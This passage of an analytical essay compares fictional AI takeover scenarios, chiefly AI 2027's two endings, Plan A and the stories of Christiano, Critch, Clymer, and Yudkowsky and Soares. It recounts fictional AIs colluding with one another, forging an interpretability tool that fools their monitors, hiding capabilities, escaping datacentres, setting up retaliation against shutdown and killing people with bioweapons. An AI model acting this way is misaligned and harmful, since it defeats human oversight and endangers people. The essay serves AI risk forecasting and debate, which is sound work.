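If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain adjusts the Spec and briefly retrains Agent-4, and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 still works against the company, but more carefully. Over the next few weeks it designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

### The race ending: two months, then two and a half years

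A reader could place humanity's defeat at any of four points in this ending. The committee votes in October 2027. December 2027 is "probably the last month" in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. In 2029 America and China agree to a peace deal that their AIs have rigged, and in mid-2030 the AI produced by that deal kills nearly everyone. People therefore spend some 30 of the 32 months between the vote and the attack unable to regain control.

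The AI gains control mostly through office work. In November, Agent-4 works out how its own network functions and rewrites much of it as orderly code, producing Agent-5. Each copy of Agent-5 surpasses the best human genius at AI research by twice as much as that genius surpasses an ordinary OpenBrain scientist. This is the clearest capability jump in AI 2027, but it isn't an awakening, because Agent-4 already knew what it was and what it wanted.

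OpenBrain uses its older AIs to monitor Agent-5. But Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5, and Agent-3 costs more to run than Agent-5, so most of the monitoring falls to Agent-2, which is far too weak to do it. Agent-5 also builds a fake tool for inspecting AI minds. The tool gives correct answers in every test, then reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. The committee is delighted and gives Agent-5 more autonomy.

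In November there is one more chance to stop. DeepCent has fallen three months behind, and China's leader fears both American power and misaligned AI. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause, and most Americans favour negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders argue against stopping while they are winning, and the president agrees. This is a second deciding choice, though less certain than the vote, because a pause might have prevented further AIs without removing Agent-5, which OpenBrain was already using.

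The December date is also debatable. Agent-5 believes that people could probably still "pull the plug" if it tried an open coup, but they don't know that they need to, because Agent-5 controls the evidence they see. If being able to stop it isn't enough without that knowledge, the point of no return could fall in November. Max Harms, in a commentary on AI 2027 that MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published under his own name, thinks humans have basically lost once Agent-5 can influence its supposed controllers. But people could still have learned what they were missing from an accident or a leak in December, so December works as the latest plausible date.

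In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that this part of the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, since many officials already want to believe what it tells them. That is a reasonable account of the lobbying, but no lobbyist could forge the inspection tool. Without the forged tool, the safety team might have found the proof it lacked in October.

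### Why the AI waits

Gwern's Clippy hurries because it wrongly thinks its makers have noticed its escape. Agent-5 has less reason to hurry, since it reads OpenBrain's internal messages and knows how little people suspect. It also cares more about succeeding than about succeeding soon. Starting to settle space a few years late would lose it a tiny fraction of what it could eventually reach, but a failed early attack could lose it everything, because people still have nuclear weapons and more physical power than it does.

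Suppose waiting reduces the eventual gain by a fraction *c* and raises the chance of success from *p* to *q*. Waiting is better whenever *q*(1 − *c*) is greater than *p*. If *c* is one in a million, an increase from 99 to 99.1 per cent is far more than enough to justify waiting. The value of *q* must account for the risk that someone discovers the plan during the delay, but Agent-5 keeps that risk low by advising the people who would have to act on the discovery.

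Agent-5 uses the time before the attack to build an economy that can run without people. In 2028 America and China set up special economic zones where AIs direct the construction of factories, which make a million robots a month by the end of the year. By waiting, Agent-5 avoids the problem PoignardAzur saw in Gwern's story, where the AI has too few robots to replace the people it kills. The delay also discredits Agent-5's critics, because the disasters they keep predicting don't happen.

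By late 2029 everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity, and each week without an attack makes people more confident that they won't. The AI attacks only when people get in the way of new factories and solar panels. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread silently and triggers them with a chemical spray.

Without the attack, billions more people in the story would survive, but the same AI would still control the world. Harms doubts that a superintelligence would need a bioweapon. He expects it to replace people with more efficient tools and keep them in something like extreme domestication, or to kill them with ordinary robots if necessary.

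### Why the second AI doesn't resist

Tegmark thought a slower takeoff with several competing projects would be more likely to produce a balance of power. AI 2027 includes a serious competitor, but the competition doesn't protect anyone. In early 2028, only China's DeepCent-2 understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. It could warn the Chinese government, but its goals also conflict with those of the people it works for, so it has more to gain from allying with Agent-5 against them.

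The two AIs agree to support each other. Each tells its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both militaries respond by giving their AIs more control. In 2029 the AIs propose peace. They jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, which supposedly wants both nations to flourish but actually serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals. The two countries replace their old AIs with it under international monitoring.

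The gradual replacement makes trust between the AIs unnecessary. If one side breaks the agreement when 30 per cent of its machines have been replaced, it has to fight those machines, which already enforce the deal, as well as all of its opponent's. This works only if the AIs can give a successor exactly the goals they agreed on. OpenBrain's researchers never learn to do that in this ending, but Agent-4 has already done it with Agent-5.

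Without the 2029 deal, the AIs might have fought and one might have ended up with everything. People would probably not have regained control either way, since by then they rely on AIs for their weapons and political advice. The deal settles which AIs' goals shape the future but has little effect on whether people have any say.

### The slowdown ending: exposing Agent-4

After a vote to slow down, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory that its half a million copies use to exchange thoughts, so they have to message each other in English. Weaker AIs check all the messages for lies, and researchers use the lies they find to train a better lie detector. OpenBrain also recruits several dozen outside specialists, which gives it about five times its previous expertise in alignment.

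The researchers then take frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, isolate them and ask them all the same questions. Each version claims that its research is too complicated for people to understand. When the researchers press for details, the versions contradict one another because they can't coordinate their answers. The researchers learn that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to read neural networks and has hidden this to control its successor. That finally persuades OpenBrain's leaders to shut it down.

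Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English, so people can read its plans, but its goals are still wrong. It makes AI research 20 times as fast, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. The researchers try many training methods, read how each one changes the models' thoughts, and by January 2028 have built Safer-2, which has the right goals.

Safer-2 is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so the slowdown has delayed OpenBrain by only about three months. Progress then resumes at full speed. Safer-3 reaches a multiplier of 200 in February, ten times that of Safer-1 less than four months earlier. The multiplier has therefore roughly doubled every month, as it did just before the vote.

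### The slowdown ending: companies, China and the committee

OpenBrain loses its lead while it rebuilds. The president restores that lead in November 2027 by merging the American companies under a plan the White House made in August. He closes the AI projects of OpenBrain's five main domestic rivals and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. The plan depends on the cooperation of the rivals' leaders, who could fight it in court but accept it in return for a place in the new project.

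The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. Some members fantasise about taking over the world by making the AIs secretly loyal to them, but nobody tries it. Some have scruples, while others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. A secret loyalty would also be hard to hide in an AI that thinks in English.

In December, diplomats consider a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. The two governments agree to none of them, because neither wants to appear to give in and neither trusts the other to comply. In February, Safer-3 gives the president three options: hold back, race or make a deal. He chooses to race, hoping that China won't go to war and that he can still make a deal if it does.

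In April OpenBrain completes Safer-4, which is far more intelligent than any person. The safety case looks sound, but AIs wrote most of it, and if it is wrong the researchers won't find out until it is too late. Some of them beg for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind. Six months after the vote, OpenBrain's leaders face much the same question about a more powerful system and this time make the riskier choice, but Safer-4 turns out to be trustworthy.

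China is less fortunate. At a summit in June, American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. The Chinese suspect a trick and run their own tests, which DeepCent-2 passes, but it may already control the computers they use. In July it secretly tells Safer-4 that it will betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 accepts and reports the conversation accurately to the White House. The president, who turned down a deal in February, now gets one whose terms the two AIs wrote. The public sees a peace treaty, but the system for enforcing it also enforces the secret bargain.

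Even in the hopeful ending, China's government loses control a year or more before anyone sees it fall. It loses control as the country replaces its chips, starting in August 2028, and falls around 2030, when China's AIs help turn pro-democracy protests into a bloodless coup. Other countries join a world government that carries the United Nations name but is plainly under American control.

Most people in this ending are healthy and well off, but whoever controls the AIs could control everyone else, as in Tegmark's prelude. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the committee to C. S. Lewis's "conditioners", people with the power to shape all later generations, a role the AIs have in the race ending. In an appendix, they write that the committee might return its power to democratic institutions, perhaps after a member alerts Congress, or keep it indefinitely. Its members would probably have settled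 this secretly among themselves in 2028.

### How many people have to choose well

In the race ending, the committee is the one clear decider, and the president who refuses the Chinese offer may be a second. The slowdown ending has at least five: the committee when it votes, OpenBrain's leaders when they shut down Agent-4, the president, the heads of the rival companies, and China's leaders, who consider war but don't start one. Any committee member able to organise a secret takeover could be another.

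After the vote, six more things have to go right for humans to stay in control without a war or a coup within the committee. OpenBrain must expose Agent-4, its researchers must find a training method that works, the companies must merge, the committee's plotters must hold back, China must avoid war, and Safer-4 must be as trustworthy as it looks. If each had an 80 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all six would be 0.8^6, or about 26 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, and the steps aren't independent. For example, an AI whose thoughts people can read makes research safer and plotting harder.

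Multiplying probabilities makes any long chain of specific events look unlikely, including both endings of AI 2027. But many events in the race ending are replaceable, while several steps in the slowdown ending have no obvious substitute. In the race ending, Agent-5 could use another weapon or make another bargain with DeepCent-2, and humans would still lose.

### Harms's objection

Harms thinks the race ending is the only realistic one. He expects Agent-4 to have read AI 2027, realise that a committee might shut it down, and escape from its datacentre as a precaution. It might also set up systems that retaliate if it is switched off. If a scandal broke, it could campaign for legal personhood, and some countries would gladly host it. If he is right, locking the shared memory in October would be too late.

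He also thinks that leaders who are used to managing people would respond to a misaligned AI by asking for better oversight rather than a different kind of mind. If one country went back to a weaker model, its rival would overtake it, and if both did, enthusiasts would take the models elsewhere. He thinks only a worldwide moratorium would be likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve.

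Harms's most technical criticism concerns Safer-2. The researchers read their models' thoughts to see which training methods work, and keep the methods that produce good thoughts. Harms warns that selecting hard for AIs that seem safe can produce AIs that are only good at seeming safe. OpenBrain reduces this danger by not training the thoughts directly to look nice. But if researchers discard enough models for having bad thoughts, they could still select one that hides them.

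Kokotajlo and colleagues concede much of this in the appendices to AI 2027. For the slowdown ending, they chose the events they thought most likely to keep humans in control, but they say the result depends on optimistic assumptions about alignment, and partly on luck and on virtuous people winning power struggles. They think slowing down is the better choice at the vote, but they don't recommend the rest of that ending as a plan. They add that Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, seem to be aiming for something like it.

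Harms acknowledges that the authors didn't mean the ending to be realistic, and guesses only that he finds it less realistic than they do. Kokotajlo has since come close to Harms's view on one point. In an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox 2026), he said it was obvious that getting an AI smarter than its makers to share their values would take more than three months, and that it would probably take more than a year. In AI 2027, Safer-2 takes about three months. One of Kokotajlo's reasons is that an AI can hide its faults from the people testing it, which is also the problem behind Bostrom's treacherous turn.

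If alignment takes years, a vote in October 2027 comes too late unless it leads to a much longer pause than the one in the story.

### Plan A: an earlier choice and a longer pause

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A", has such a pause. Its six authors include four of the five who wrote AI 2027. The fifth, Scott Alexander, called it a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but American and Chinese action delays it by ten years. ITmedia's *US–China Agreement Needed to Avoid Ruin by AI*, an article in Japanese, gives the main steps:

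| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | America and China agree to stop developing new models but keep using existing ones. |
| By 2030 | Most countries join a consortium to manage AI development. |
| 2030–2035 | AI gradually reaches the level of top human experts. |
| 2035–2039 | Governments hold AI at that level while researchers work on alignment. |
| From 2040 | Governments relax the limits and allow superintelligence, provided the safety methods work. |

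The plot depends first on whether an American president decides in 2028 or 2029 to seek a deal. China then has to accept it, and eventually so does every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Kokotajlo predicted in a Washington Post interview, reported by the Croatian site tportal in *Author of the Ominous Scenario 'AI 2027' Now Has a Plan*, that a president will at some point panic about AI. He hopes people will already be discussing ideas like Plan A by then.

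The 2029 deal is decisive by the deletion test, because without it companies race to superintelligence by 2030. But signing it doesn't secure the ending. Governments have to keep it going for eleven years, through the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. If the deal had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 57 per cent chance of lasting until 2040 (0.95^11).

Kokotajlo pictures continuous cooperation rather than one treaty that settles everything. He told Rodriguez and Cox that it would be like American-Soviet cooperation in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials in constant contact. He pointed out that this cooperation worked without full trust, since the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project at the time. He also now thinks that America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Chinese progress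 depends heavily on American progress, so this would slow both countries, and the first step would need only one government's consent.

Plan A tries to make a collapse of the deal less dangerous. Companies would keep building datacentres during a pause, so a later race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power and go faster than the one the deal had prevented. If the deal broke down, governments would destroy the datacentres built since it was signed, which Plan A calls mutually assured compute destruction. In principle, this would return everyone to roughly where they were when they signed, although researchers would still know what they had learned since then.

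Each side also has to be able to check that the other is complying. *AI 2040* argues that this is feasible because about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large datacentres that governments could declare and inspect. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the project's own assessment describes some of the core verification work as not started or behind schedule. He adds that even perfect inspections wouldn't give either government a reason to keep accepting the deal as its leaders and relative power changed. A LessWrong post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan is only half a deal because it has no procedures for making decisions. Without such procedures, every later decision about how capable AI is allowed to become could reopen the whole negotiation.

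A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why, once politicians believe that AI companies are too powerful, the government wouldn't simply take them over. A takeover would be easier to explain to voters than a complicated deal, and it could put the technology in even fewer hands.

Plan A leaves such choices out because it is a recommendation. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario assumes the government does what its authors advise. He and his colleagues put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent, and he thinks it would still carry roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. Together, these figures give a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look*, that it is worth recommending what would be good, even to people who probably won't listen.

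### The completed tables

The race ending:

| Kind of event | Event and date | Does the ending follow without it? | Deciders | Time since the previous marked event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding choice | The committee votes to continue, October 2027 | No, if it votes to slow down | The committee | – |
| Capability jump | Agent-4 redesigns itself as Agent-5, November 2027 | Perhaps, but later | None | About 1 month |
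| Awakening | None | – | – | – |
| Deciding choice | The president refuses a treaty, November 2027 | Perhaps not | The president | Less than a month |
| Point of no return | Probably December 2027 | No, if Agent-5 never gains people's trust | None afterwards | About 1 month; 2 months after the vote |
| Open seizure | Biological attack, mid-2030 | Yes; the AI already has control | None | About 2½ years |

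The slowdown ending, in which the committee controls the most powerful AIs:

| Kind of event | Event and date | Does the ending follow without it? | Deciders | Time since the previous marked event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding choice | The committee votes to slow down, October 2027 | No | The committee | – |
| Deciding choice | OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, autumn 2027 | No | OpenBrain's leaders | Weeks |
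| Deciding choice | The American companies merge, November 2027 | Probably not; DeepCent would pull ahead | The president and the rival companies' leaders | Weeks |
| Deciding choice | The president races instead of making a deal, February 2028 | Perhaps not; China might keep more power | The president, and China's leaders, who could start a war | About 3 months |
| Capability jump | No single one; rapid growth from Safer-1 to Safer-4, April 2028 | No, if the whole rise goes | None | About 2 months after the president's choice |
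| Awakening | None | – | – | – |
| Point of no return | For China's government, the second half of 2028; for the American public, unclear | No, if China never replaces its chips | China's leaders, until then | About 3 to 8 months |
| Open seizure | Coup in China, around 2030 | Probably; China's AIs already serve the bargain | None | About 1 to 2 years |

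## Other takeover stories of the same years, read the same way

In both AI 2027 and Plan A, people in power reach a moment when they can choose a different future. Researchers and forecasters published at least five other detailed stories between 2019 and 2025, and most of them have no such moment.

### Christiano: control lost through measurement and dependence

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) tells a two-part story meant to replace the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

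In Part I, machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure quickly than goals they can't. A system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because each attempt either works or fails, but not how to help Bob decide whether he should, because nobody can score the answer. Companies, police forces and legislatures hand more and more work to systems that pursue profit, low complaint figures or the appearance of solving problems. This helps at first, but later the companies manipulate their customers, the police hide their failures, and correcting the measures becomes too complicated for people.

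No single event in Part I passes the deletion test. If one company or police force refused the new systems, the others would keep using them. Christiano includes resistance, but the popular movements for reform don't know what to aim at, and countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people disagree about whether anything is wrong, since most of them really are getting richer. He thinks there may never be a point when everyone recognises the failure.

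Part II adds AI systems that want influence for its own sake. Training tries many behaviors and keeps the ones that score well. A system that wants influence will score well, because doing its job is the best way to be given more to do. Training may therefore select such systems without anyone intending it, and testing whether systems "seem nice" favors those best at appearing nice. Christiano also sees reason for hope, because training changes a system gradually, and it may acquire roughly the right goals before it is clever enough to gain anything by faking them. He didn't know how often each outcome would happen.

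In Christiano's story, influence-seeking systems behave usefully until society depends on so much automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes a few systems misbehave, which worsens the shock and sets off others. The takeover could also be quiet, with generals giving an order and finding that nothing happens. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn carried out by many systems across an economy, without needing a single AI or a shared plan. A different shock could have the same effect, as in Kasirzadeh's example. The point of no return comes before the shock, when recovery stops being possible, and people may get little warning of it. Christiano warns that if they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one.

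Many readers read Part I as a long, peaceful decline. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman objected that Christiano's wording hid the fact that AI systems would end up controlling the world's armies. Christiano agreed that he had understated the end state. He expected a robot takeover soon after Part I, perhaps about a year later, and described Part I as "the last moments where we could have actually done something to avoid doom". He had concentrated on that period because it would be far too late to act once robots were killing people.

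The best-known gradual takeover story may therefore cover only a year or two. It is gradual in that no single event does the damage. Shulman doubted that a half-controlled world would last even that long. He thought people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to undo the manipulation, and people without it would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano's median expectation was that researchers would solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe, so he was describing what failure would look like if it came.

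### Critch: the same ending with different characters

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) most directly tests whether a takeover needs particular characters. Critch had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and as an algorithmic stock trader, and his main story is about markets.

Companies buy software that advises their managers, and it soon does the managers' jobs. The most automated companies make deals faster than people can, so they increasingly trade with one another and form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to convince a court that anyone has suffered harm. By the time people agree that the web isn't serving them, its facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. It gradually uses up the farmland, drinking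 water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

Critch then rewrites the story with different actors taking the steps, and the ending is the same each time. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the web rather than lose its business, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries relax their rules to attract the automated companies, and the strict ones have to follow or fall behind.

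Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but they all arrive. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop the idea, explained that such failures are easier to understand through roles and market structure than through what particular firms do.

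Only the pressure to produce more, faster, is essential to the plot. The five-step procedure lists events, and this pressure is a condition, so a reader who only filled in the table would miss it. Critch suggests that weakening the pressure might work better than correcting or shutting down AIs one by one, though he thinks both are probably necessary.

Critch's story ends in extinction because it combines competition with the assumption that the companies' real objectives are opaque products of their training and don't match what people want. A fully automated company that faithfully served its shareholders could trade just as quickly, but its shareholders would want breathable air. Without mismatched objectives, competition would still push people out of their jobs, but it is much less clear that it would kill them. Faithful companies could still destroy a shared resource such as clean air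 if nobody stopped them, but their owners would have the money and the motive to enforce a limit.

Another version of the production web takes little more than a year. On the first day, a company releases free software for automated bargaining, and developers use it to build organisations that run without staff. Five exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. They build free houses, give cars and yachts to homeowners who might object, and run anonymous news sites that praise the new economy. Early in the second year, three of the organisations start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

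In Critch's story, each factory produces five new factories a day. If none shut down, the number would multiply by six every day, and one factory would become 1,679,616 (6^8) in eight days. This stage of the story lasts months, so exhausted resources or something else must slow the growth considerably.

Unlike Tegmark's fast takeoffs, this one has many competing organisations throughout. The takeover is quick, but no single organisation decides the outcome, and the three with the factories divide the planet between them to avoid a fight.

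Critch's shortest story comes closest to turning on one moment. Two countries each build a system to detect an attack and respond by annihilating the enemy. One system malfunctions, and everyone dies. In a second version, people watch the screens under public orders to retaliate, and they do. If one team disobeyed, the war might not start, but Critch doesn't show anyone considering it. Without the malfunction, everyone would survive that day, but both countries would still be in danger from the next false alarm.

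### Kokotajlo's story that stops before the takeover

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) describes each year from 2022 to 2026. Companies build larger language models, then learn to combine them into systems that act as assistants. Political campaigns, governments and websites use AI to find out which messages change people's minds. By 2026 the internet has split into a few territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda, and politicians from these territories can hardly agree on anything. Hundreds of millions of people are talking to chatbots when the story ends, and no takeover has happened.

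"What 2026 Looks Like" has the least dramatic version of machine self-awareness in any of these works. Its chatbots learn what they are over several years, through customer feedback, and no scene depends on it. Users ask them millions of times a day what they feel and want. A chatbot that doesn't know it is a neural network gives disappointing answers, so training corrects it. Chatbots also learn to keep their stories about themselves consistent, because contradictions embarrass the companies. Nobody in the story can tell whether the chatbots mean what they say.

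Kokotajlo later explained in a comment that his unfinished draft for 2027 included an AI takeover. He ended the published story at 2026 because he found takeover difficult and confusing to write about, and he wanted to publish the rest. He worried that readers who expected AI to develop slowly had found the story reasonable without noticing that it was leading to a takeover.

Even without the ending, the propaganda matters to the plot because it leaves governments unable to respond. It is also the part that held up worst. Collier (2026) asked Kokotajlo why in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo suggested that he had expected technology companies to keep using moderation to favour the left, and the right to build a separate internet in response. Instead, many companies stopped, and some changed sides. He added that the effect of propaganda might be as large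 as he had feared without anyone outside the companies being able to measure it. If he was wrong about propaganda, governments in 2026 have more freedom to act than those in his story, at least on AI.

### Clymer, and Yudkowsky and Soares: one AI that hides its aims

Two stories from 2025 return to a single AI. One is *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025), by Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher at Redwood Research. *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that includes a reading of the story, calls it fictional yet plausible. In the story, a company trains a system called U3 by having it repeatedly improve itself. U3 takes over the company's research and develops aims of its own while appearing cooperative. Some people worry that they can't understand its thoughts, but their colleagues ignore them because of competition with other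 companies and countries. U3 secretly gains control of the company's computers. Later in the story, America and China go to war, and an engineered plague kills most people.

The plot closely resembles the race ending of AI 2027, but without the committee's vote. The pressure to continue is so strong that the company's failure to stop looks less like a choice. If the company had stopped, a competitor might have built something similar, so by the deletion test, stopping would only have delayed the takeover.

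The other story takes up the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, overnight on a huge number of chips to see whether it can solve famous mathematical problems. Sable doesn't think in English, and during the run it works out that it could get more of what it wants if the company didn't control it. A copy later escapes, earns and steals money, and arranges the release of a virus that causes cancer. The survivors depend on AI for treatment and on robots for labour, which gives Sable the computing power and machines it needs to become superintelligent and do without people.

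Sable's story is the only one of the five with anything like HQU's night at MoogleBook. Like HQU, Sable recognises its position but gains no new aim, because it already has its strange preferences when the run begins. The plague makes people more dependent on the AI that caused it, so after its escape Sable gains much of its power through the same delegation that Christiano describes.

### The five stories in one table

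| Story | Capability jump | Awakening | Deciding choice and decider | Point of no return | Open seizure | What carries the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, Part I | None | None | None | No clear date | None | Delegation and competition |
| Christiano, Part II | None | None | None | When society couldn't recover from many failures at once | A cascade of failures, or orders that nobody carries out | Dependence on automation, and training that favours influence-seekers |
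| Critch, production web | None in the slow versions | None | None | When people can no longer live without the web or shut it down | None; resources run out | Competition between automated firms that trade with each other |
| Critch, flash war | None | None | None shown as open | The false alarm | The war | Each country's threat to destroy the other |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | None | None; chatbots learn about themselves over years | None | Not reached | Not reached | Commercial competition and propaganda |
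| Clymer | U3 improves itself | None; its aims develop in secret | Perhaps the company's leaders, who ignore warnings | Probably when U3 controls the company's computers | War and plague | Competition, and one AI's secret plan |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | The overnight run | Partly, during the run | None | Probably when a copy escapes | Late, once Sable no longer needs people | One AI's secret plan, then dependence |

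Of these five stories, only Clymer's has a candidate for a deciding choice, and it is a weak one. Across all eight works, including the three main texts, only Gwern's story and the Sable story have an awakening, in which a machine reaches a crucial realisation about itself in one night. AI 2027 is the only one of the eight that builds its plot around a choice that could clearly have gone either way.

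The table omits the time between events because readers can't measure it in several of these stories. Kokotajlo complained in 2021 that Christiano's stories gave no dates, durations or numbers. A plot without dates can look more gradual than its author intended, as Shulman's exchange with Christiano showed.

These five stories are a small sample, chosen because they are well known, and they aren't independent. Kokotajlo said Christiano's stories were close to what he wanted to write, and he later led the team behind AI 2027. Christiano, Critch and Kokotajlo all published on LessWrong, where readers also argued about Gwern's story. Readers can therefore learn something about one community's habits from how many of the stories lack an awakening, but very little about how likely an awakening is.

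### How gradual disempowerment is supposed to work

In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues turned the idea behind several of these plots into a general argument. Societies have served people's interests partly because they needed people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and cultures have depended on people to make and pass on ideas. If AI can do all this better and more cheaply, each organisation has a reason to use it, and people lose the influence that came from being needed.

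The losses reinforce one another. A company with few employees has less reason to care what workers want and more money to spend on lobbying. A government that gets its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to voters. AI-made culture can then make the new arrangement seem normal. All this can happen without any AI escaping or plotting, and with many of the systems doing just what their owners ask.

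Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss of human influence as permanent and global. The loss is accumulative by the deletion test, as it is in Kasirzadeh's account.

### Jedlička's objection

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, built a whole critique around that question in August 2026. He concentrated on Kasirzadeh and on Kulveit and colleagues, and his argument runs as follows:

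1. Both accounts describe feedback that makes the harm worse, but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse it.
2. They can do this because they treat technology as the main cause of events and society as something that technology acts upon. This view, technological determinism, fits history badly.
3. People respond to what they believe is happening. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Beliefs about AI could have effects just as real.
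4. People who share such beliefs organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did so in the 1830s. In the 2020s, writers have gone on strike over AI. Jedlička imagines future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on AI, and radicals who have lost work or freedom because of it.
5. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so they won't all adopt AI in the same way or at the same speed.
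6. The future is therefore more likely to branch, reverse or change suddenly than to follow one smooth decline.

The missing mechanism is organised human reaction. Jedlička adds that this reaction could come before the technology that provokes it. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to an expected AI breakthrough become strong enough to redirect AI development. People frightened by a forecast of superintelligence could then prevent it from coming true. Plan A depends on much the same process.

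### Whether the objection succeeds

Jedlička is right that a convincing story has to say what opponents do and why they fail. By his account, Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt only in passing and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. That is a serious answer, but it needs more explanation, because people have to build those forces and order them to act against the public, and any of those people might refuse.

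But people who resist may not win. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that the authorities might crush an uprising and strengthen the existing order for decades. A gradual account can include strikes, riots and bans and still end the same way.

Critch had already written such a story. In the version where the banks automate, people ask their governments to shut down the production web, but the governments do nothing because they would have to fight a civil war against both the companies and the people who depend on them. Like Jedlička's loyalists, these dependent people make the takeover harder to reverse. Christiano's popular reform movements fail instead because nobody understands the system well enough to know what to demand.

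Timing matters more than whether people object. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need will disappear. People would have to resist while they still have work to withhold, which may be before most of them have lost anything. Jedlička's best reply is that people can act on losses they expect as well as losses they have suffered. He also points out that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may organise better than weavers could. Neither point shows that they would act early enough, and he acknowledges that such upheavals are very hard to predict.

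His argument about differences between countries also supports two opposite conclusions. Some places might keep human control after others had lost it, as in Shulman's exchange with Christiano, where he imagined AI systems in charge of America and China while humans still controlled Japan's. But Christiano and Critch expected countries that hold back to fall behind, and then either to give in or to lose the power to protect themselves. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's social protections might help it absorb the loss of jobs, but they would not by themselves enable it to compete with those who caused the loss.

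The critique therefore weakens the claim that humans would lose control smoothly and without a fight much more than the claim that they would lose it at all. Jedlička allows that events might follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and he leaves for later research the question of when each of his mechanisms would be strong enough to change the outcome. Until someone answers it, a writer could use the same mechanisms to justify a successful revolt, a failed one or a war between the two camps.

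## Whether the decisive moment is a forecast or a storytelling convenience

An author might build a takeover story around one night or one vote because they expect something like it to happen, because a story is hard to construct without such a scene, or because they want to show readers where they could intervene. An author can have all three reasons, but only the first makes the scene a forecast.

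### What the authors expect

The *AI 2027* team expects a short period that decides much of what follows. In an August 2026 AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that a fast takeoff might include a "lock-in moment", when one actor or a small group could take over the world. Many AIs might exist afterwards, but their roles would depend on what those people chose. He called this a simplification.

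He expects a fast takeoff because AI research could speed itself up. In the simplest version of the model his team built after AI 2027, computing power stays fixed and only the software improves. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency multiplies research effort by 10^M, because better AIs choose better experiments. The next tenfold gain requires 10^β times as much accumulated research, so each gain takes 10^(β − M) times as long as the one before. Every gain takes half as long as the last if M is larger than β by 0.3, and twice as long if M is smaller by 0.3.

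Everything in this model changes continuously, but a small difference between two numbers determines whether progress explodes or slows down. Nobody can measure either number well. Lifland's team estimated M partly by surveying people about how much better the best researchers are than typical ones at choosing experiments.

Other people expect ability itself to jump. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), by the research group AI Impacts, calls progress discontinuous when one advance goes far beyond what past trends would predict. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The paper measures a jump in years of past progress, so if the best score on a test had been rising by two points a year and a new system raised it by twenty, the jump would be ten years.

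The usual argument for a jump is that a technology's first key inventions are more abrupt than its later improvements. The first aeroplane that could fly more than a few kilometres was a leap, but airliners now improve slightly each year. If AGI depends on a few ideas that nobody has had yet, it will be at the same early stage as the first aeroplane, however mature computers are.

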